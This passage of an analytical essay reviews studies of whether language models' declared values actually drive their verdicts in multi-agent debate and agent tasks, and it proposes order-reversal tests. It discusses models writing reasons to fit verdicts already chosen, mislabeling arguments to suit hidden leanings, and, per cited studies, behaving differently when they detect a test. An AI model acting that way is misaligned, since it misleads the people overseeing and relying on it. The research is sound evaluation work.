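*Multi-Agent Debate for Belief Optimization in Defeasible Domains* (Giovannelli and Kent, 2026) builds declared values into a debate between language models. In its system, CHAL (Council of Hierarchical Agentic Language), each debater has one of twelve worldviews, such as empiricism or supernaturalism. Each debater keeps its position as a structured record of definitions, assumptions, evidence, claims, known objections and open questions, with a thesis at the top. Definitions, assumptions, evidence and claims each have a strength between 0 and 1, and a claim can't be stronger than its weakest support.

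By default, the strength of the thesis is the average strength of its n claims multiplied by n/(n + 1). Three claims of strength 0.8 give 0.8 × 3/4 = 0.6, and a thesis with a single claim can never exceed 0.5.

In each round the debaters challenge parts of each other's records, and the defender refutes, concedes or defers. A separate model then judges each exchange. It scores both sides from 0 to 1 on logic and on ethics, using a system of logic and an ethical theory that the user selects. The two scores combine as

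total = w_L × logic + w_E × ethics, where w_L + w_E = 1.

A side wins the exchange if its total leads by at least a set threshold; otherwise the exchange stays unresolved. When a challenge succeeds, the defender has to weaken its position. The declared weights thus belong to the judge, not the debaters.

The debaters choose their attacks from a list sorted by the three ASPIC+ types. One rebutting strategy is to argue that another obligation overrides the one the opponent relies on, as the resident would if she said that the duty to prevent deaths outweighs the duty not to watch people. One undercutting strategy is to point out a conflict among the opponent's own values, for instance that the council already films its car park to protect parked cars. Another undercutting strategy is to argue that a moral principle doesn't apply to the case. In the main experiment, each debater made about 25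 attacks per debate, and on average only about one was a rebutting attack.

That experiment used OpenAI's o4-mini for every role. For each setting of the judge's weights, an empiricist and a supernaturalist held ten five-round debates on whether free will exists. The ethical theory was Kantian, and the judge tended to penalize denials of free will as a threat to autonomy.

| Judge's weights | Empiricist's wins | Supernaturalist's wins | Exchanges left unresolved |
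|---|---|---|---|
| Logic only | 8 | 2 | 7.8% |
| Half logic, half ethics | 10 | 0 | 11.8% |
| Ethics only | 2 | 9 | 73.2% |

(The last row adds up to 11, presumably because of a tie.)

Moving all the weight from logic to ethics changed which side usually won, so the declared weights did affect verdicts. But when ethics had half the weight, the supernaturalist lost every debate, and the share of challenges it successfully defended against fell from 25.3 to 13.5 percent. Someone who knew only the weights would have expected it to improve, because it did well when only ethics counted.

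Giovannelli and Kent suggest that challenges succeeded more often in this setting because the ethics score added a way to attack determinism. That would have favoured the supernaturalist, but the success rate of the supernaturalist's challenges stayed at 49 percent, while the empiricist's rose from 68 to 79 percent. The reason for the increase is hard to know from one question and one model.

A user can set either weight to zero, but Giovannelli and Kent concede that this doesn't remove the corresponding values from the model, which acquires implicit values from its training. Setting the ethics weight to zero removes the ethics score from the formula, but a moral leaning could still affect the logic score, perhaps by changing how much evidence the judge requires for a claim that conflicts with that leaning.

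The debaters' worldviews did not constrain them much either. When only logic counted, the supernaturalist typically lost its claims about a non-physical soul and replaced them with evidence from neuroscience. Giovannelli and Kent found its position in the final round "philosophically unrecognizable" from its opening one. An opponent who had prepared to attack belief in the soul would have succeeded and then faced a different argument. CHAL at least records the replacement, so the opponent could see it.

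### Causes that nobody would offer as reasons

One way to test whether a model's reasons explain its answer is to change something that isn't a reason. Sachdeva and van Nuenen (2025) did this in *Interaction Protocol Shapes Moral Judgment in Multi-Agent Debate* by changing which model spoke first. They had GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash assign blame in 1,000 dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They chose the posts that most divided human commenters.

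In one protocol, two models answered at the same time, read each other's answers, and could then revise their own, for up to four rounds. In the other, they took turns, so the second model read the first one's verdict before giving its own.

GPT-4.1 rarely changed its verdict when the models answered simultaneously, but it usually agreed with Claude when Claude answered first. In the simultaneous format, the two initially disagreed on 339 of the 1,000 dilemmas. Claude changed its initial verdict in 282 and GPT-4.1 in only 31. When they took turns and Claude went first, GPT-4.1 agreed immediately in nearly 90 percent of dilemmas, compared with 66 percent initial agreement in the simultaneous format. When GPT-4.1 went first, Claude agreed immediately in about 40 percent.

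Sachdeva and van Nuenen estimated these effects with a statistical model that accounted for differences between dilemmas and for each model's usual verdicts. For GPT-4.1, each matching verdict earlier in the same round multiplied the odds of giving that verdict by about 9. The multiplier was about 5 for Gemini and about 1, meaning no effect, for Claude.

In the simultaneous debates, GPT-4.1 read Claude's reasons after giving its own verdict and hardly ever changed that verdict. Claude's reasons may still have persuaded it when Claude spoke first, but this result makes that less likely. GPT-4.1's explanations stressed personal autonomy and honest communication, yet someone who wanted a different verdict might have done better by speaking first than by attacking either value.

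The verdicts in this study are choices, but the researchers inferred the values from written explanations. For each explanation, another model, Gemini 2.5 Flash, chose up to five values from a list of 48. Its choices matched a human judge's only moderately, with an average overlap of 0.53, where 1 would mean identical lists.

The overlap between two models' values rose by 30 to 60 percent when they began by disagreeing and later agreed, and by 6 to 17 percent when they never agreed. The study's design can't show whether a change in values led to the new verdict, or whether a model changed its verdict first and then wrote reasons to suit it.

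Sachdeva and van Nuenen also told the models to emphasise empathy and understanding. The models appealed to that value 20 to 40 percent more, but the debates went much the same way. This is weak evidence that a model's stated values differ from the ones that drive it, because empathy doesn't favour any particular verdict. Telling the models to rank honesty above loyalty would have been a better test. All three models have since been superseded, and none was a reasoning model, so newer ones may behave differently.

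### Many values in one argument

Li, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Value-Rich, Differently Organized*, also infer values from text, and they explicitly draw no conclusions about a model's internal beliefs. For each of 60 topics from Chinese debating competitions, they compared a human debate with debates generated by GPT-5.4, Claude 3.6 Sonnet, Qwen3.6-Plus, DeepSeek-V3.2 and a purpose-built debating system. One program extracted the premises from each turn, and another divided each premise among ten broad values, such as security, tradition and benevolence.

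Li and colleagues measure how focused a turn is using entropy, −Σ p ln p, where p is each value's share of the turn. A turn entirely about security scores 0, one split evenly between security and tradition scores 0.69, and one spread evenly over all ten values scores 2.30. The generated debates often drew on at least as many values as the human ones, but their individual turns were less focused.

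An unfocused argument is hard for an opponent to answer even if the model acts on every value in it. Suppose the reply to the resident appeals to privacy, fairness, tradition and economy without ranking them. If she defeats the privacy argument, the others remain, and the text doesn't show which of them matters. A VAF gives each argument one value, so the model would have to make a separate argument for each.

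### Assigned values and values in action

*The Failure Happens Before the Drift* (Atif, Saha and Choudhury, 2026) tested whether language models express the values they are assigned. It used about 1,200 personas, each based on a respondent to the World Values Survey. Each persona had a high, medium or low position on two scales, from traditional to secular-rational values and from survival to self-expression. GPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemma 4 E4B played the personas in about 4,000 conversations on 15 topics, such as limits on farmers' water use. The researchers then compared the assigned values with those expressed in the conversations.

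About half of the personas failed to express their assigned values from the start, while only 2 to 7 percent drifted as the conversations went on. So an opponent who prepared rebuttals from a persona's profile would often have prepared the wrong ones. Removing demographic details such as country and religion made some models follow the profile more closely, perhaps because they had been responding to demographic stereotypes.

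Personas with a persuasive style were especially likely to depart from their assigned values. Atif and colleagues assigned the styles at random, so other differences between the personas probably don't explain this. The result is a bad sign for disputes, because each side is trying to persuade.

Conversations still show only what a model writes, whereas *Agent-ValueBench* (Dong, Feng and colleagues, 2026) measures the values shown in an agent's choices. It has 4,335 tasks in 394 simulated software environments. Each task gives an agent a job in which two values conflict, but the instructions don't mention the conflict. Psychologists checked two example solutions for each task, one favouring each value. A language model then scores the agent's steps against criteria for both values, so the results still depend on a model's judgement.

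Dong and colleagues use these scores to estimate a strength θ for each value. The probability that value v prevails over value u is θ_v / (θ_v + θ_u). If privacy has strength 3 and economy has strength 1, privacy prevails 75 percent of the time. This is weaker than the order in a VAF, which settles every conflict between the same two values the same way. An opponent who knew these strengths exactly could still predict only how often a rebuttal would work.

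Dong and colleagues also gave four models the same value conflicts as multiple-choice questions and as tasks, and found very different priorities in the two formats. The ranking a model gives when asked may therefore predict its actions poorly. They add a theorem to support this, but it establishes little more than that two ways of using a model show the same values exactly when they produce the same pattern of results.

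When acting as agents, 14 models from ten families had similar priorities. On a standard list of moral values, care or loyalty came first for 11 models. On a list of everyday values, privacy was in the bottom two for all 14. If the council's model resembles these, the resident has some reason to doubt that privacy explains the model's refusal.

The software that runs the agent also changed its priorities, and instructions written to steer its values changed them more. This result is more encouraging for declared values than the experiment with empathy, because here instructions affected what agents did. A declared order should therefore refer to the whole system, including its instructions, not just the model.

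### What a formal graph can guarantee

One remedy is to take the final decision away from the model, as argumentative language models and ArgEval do, so that the graph faithfully explains the last step. The council could do the same with values. The model would write the arguments and label each with a value, and a program would apply the council's published ranking of those values. If the resident defeated an argument the result depended on, the result would have to change.

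But the model still decides what goes into the graph. Suppose the council ranks life first and something in the model's training biases it against cameras. The model could write that drivers will brake suddenly and die, or label "constant surveillance makes people ill" as an argument about life instead of privacy. The program would apply the declared order correctly and reject the camera. The resident could attack the label or the premise, but she would learn nothing useful from the order.

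CHAL has the same weakness, because the formula is fixed but the judge supplies the scores. In one exchange with equal weights for logic and ethics, the supernaturalist questioned how the empiricist interpreted data about brain activity. The judge scored the empiricist higher on logic (0.8 to 0.6) and lower on ethics (0.3 to 0.5). Both totals came to 0.55, so the exchange stayed unresolved.

In the other exchange, the judge wrote that the empiricist had resolved the objection and that the supernaturalist's logic was "equally sound". The supernaturalist still won, 0.8 to 0.5. If the logic scores were equal, the ethics scores must have differed by 0.6, three times the gap in the first exchange. The challenges were similar and the weights were the same, so the empiricist could not have used the declared weights to predict the larger gap.

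The premises can also be unsound. In the tied exchange, the empiricist relied on a study by "Doe et al. (2024)", which looks like a placeholder rather than a real paper, yet the judge rated the defence as strong. A graph can't correct this because it only passes a premise's strength on to the conclusion.

The council could reduce the problem by not showing the order to the model that writes and labels the arguments. The labels then couldn't depend on the order, although they could still depend on the model's other leanings. A second model, or the resident herself, could label the same arguments independently, and the council could publish any disagreements.

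### Reversing the declared order

A more direct test is to reverse the declared order of values and check whether decisions change as predicted. CHAL ran a rough version of this test by changing the weights, but it used only one question and made no predictions for individual exchanges. The insulin case shows how to build a better test.

With only the first three arguments in that case (A, B and C), Hal must pay whether life or property ranks higher. Once D is added (nobody should die because they are poor), he must pay only if property ranks higher. Reversing the ranking should therefore change the answer to "Must Hal pay?" only when D is included.

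The test would need many new cases with these two structures, since Hal and Carla are probably in a model's training data. The instructions would limit the model to the listed arguments. Each case would run once under each order, and the pair would count as correct only if both answers matched the prediction. The table shows how often models that follow different rules would get a pair right.

| How the model decides | Short cases (no D) | Long cases (with D) |
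|---|---|---|
| Applies the declared order to the graph | 100% | 100% |
| Ignores the order and always requires payment | 100% | 0% |
| Accepts only arguments from the top-ranked value | 0% | 100% |
| Answers at random | 25% | 25% |

Without the short cases, a model could pass by endorsing whatever goes with the top-ranked value. Repeating each run would show how often answers change when the prompt stays the same. Shuffling the arguments would show whether their position affects the answers more than the value order does.

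A model that passes the test can apply a ranking of values that someone gives it. To find out whether the model's own stated values drive its decisions, a tester would first ask it to rank them, use that ranking to predict its decisions in new cases, and only then reverse the ranking. Some of the cases should be tasks, because models may act differently from how they answer questions.

Another version would test the rebuttals. The tester asks the model to decide a case, identify the decisive argument, and list any other arguments that would be enough on their own and any that are irrelevant. In cases where the model lists no other sufficient argument, the tester supplies a fact that defeats only the decisive one. In matching runs, the tester instead supplies a fact that defeats an argument listed as irrelevant. If decisions change equally often in both sets of runs, the model's stated reasons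 don't help an opponent choose a rebuttal.

A failed reversal isn't always a fault, because a model might refuse to put property above life whatever its instructions say, and its developer might be glad of that. An opponent would still have learned that the model doesn't follow its declared order.

Models may also behave differently when they detect a test, according to some studies that Sachdeva and van Nuenen cite. The council could make the test harder to detect by building the cases from real letters about cameras, which already contain residents' objections.
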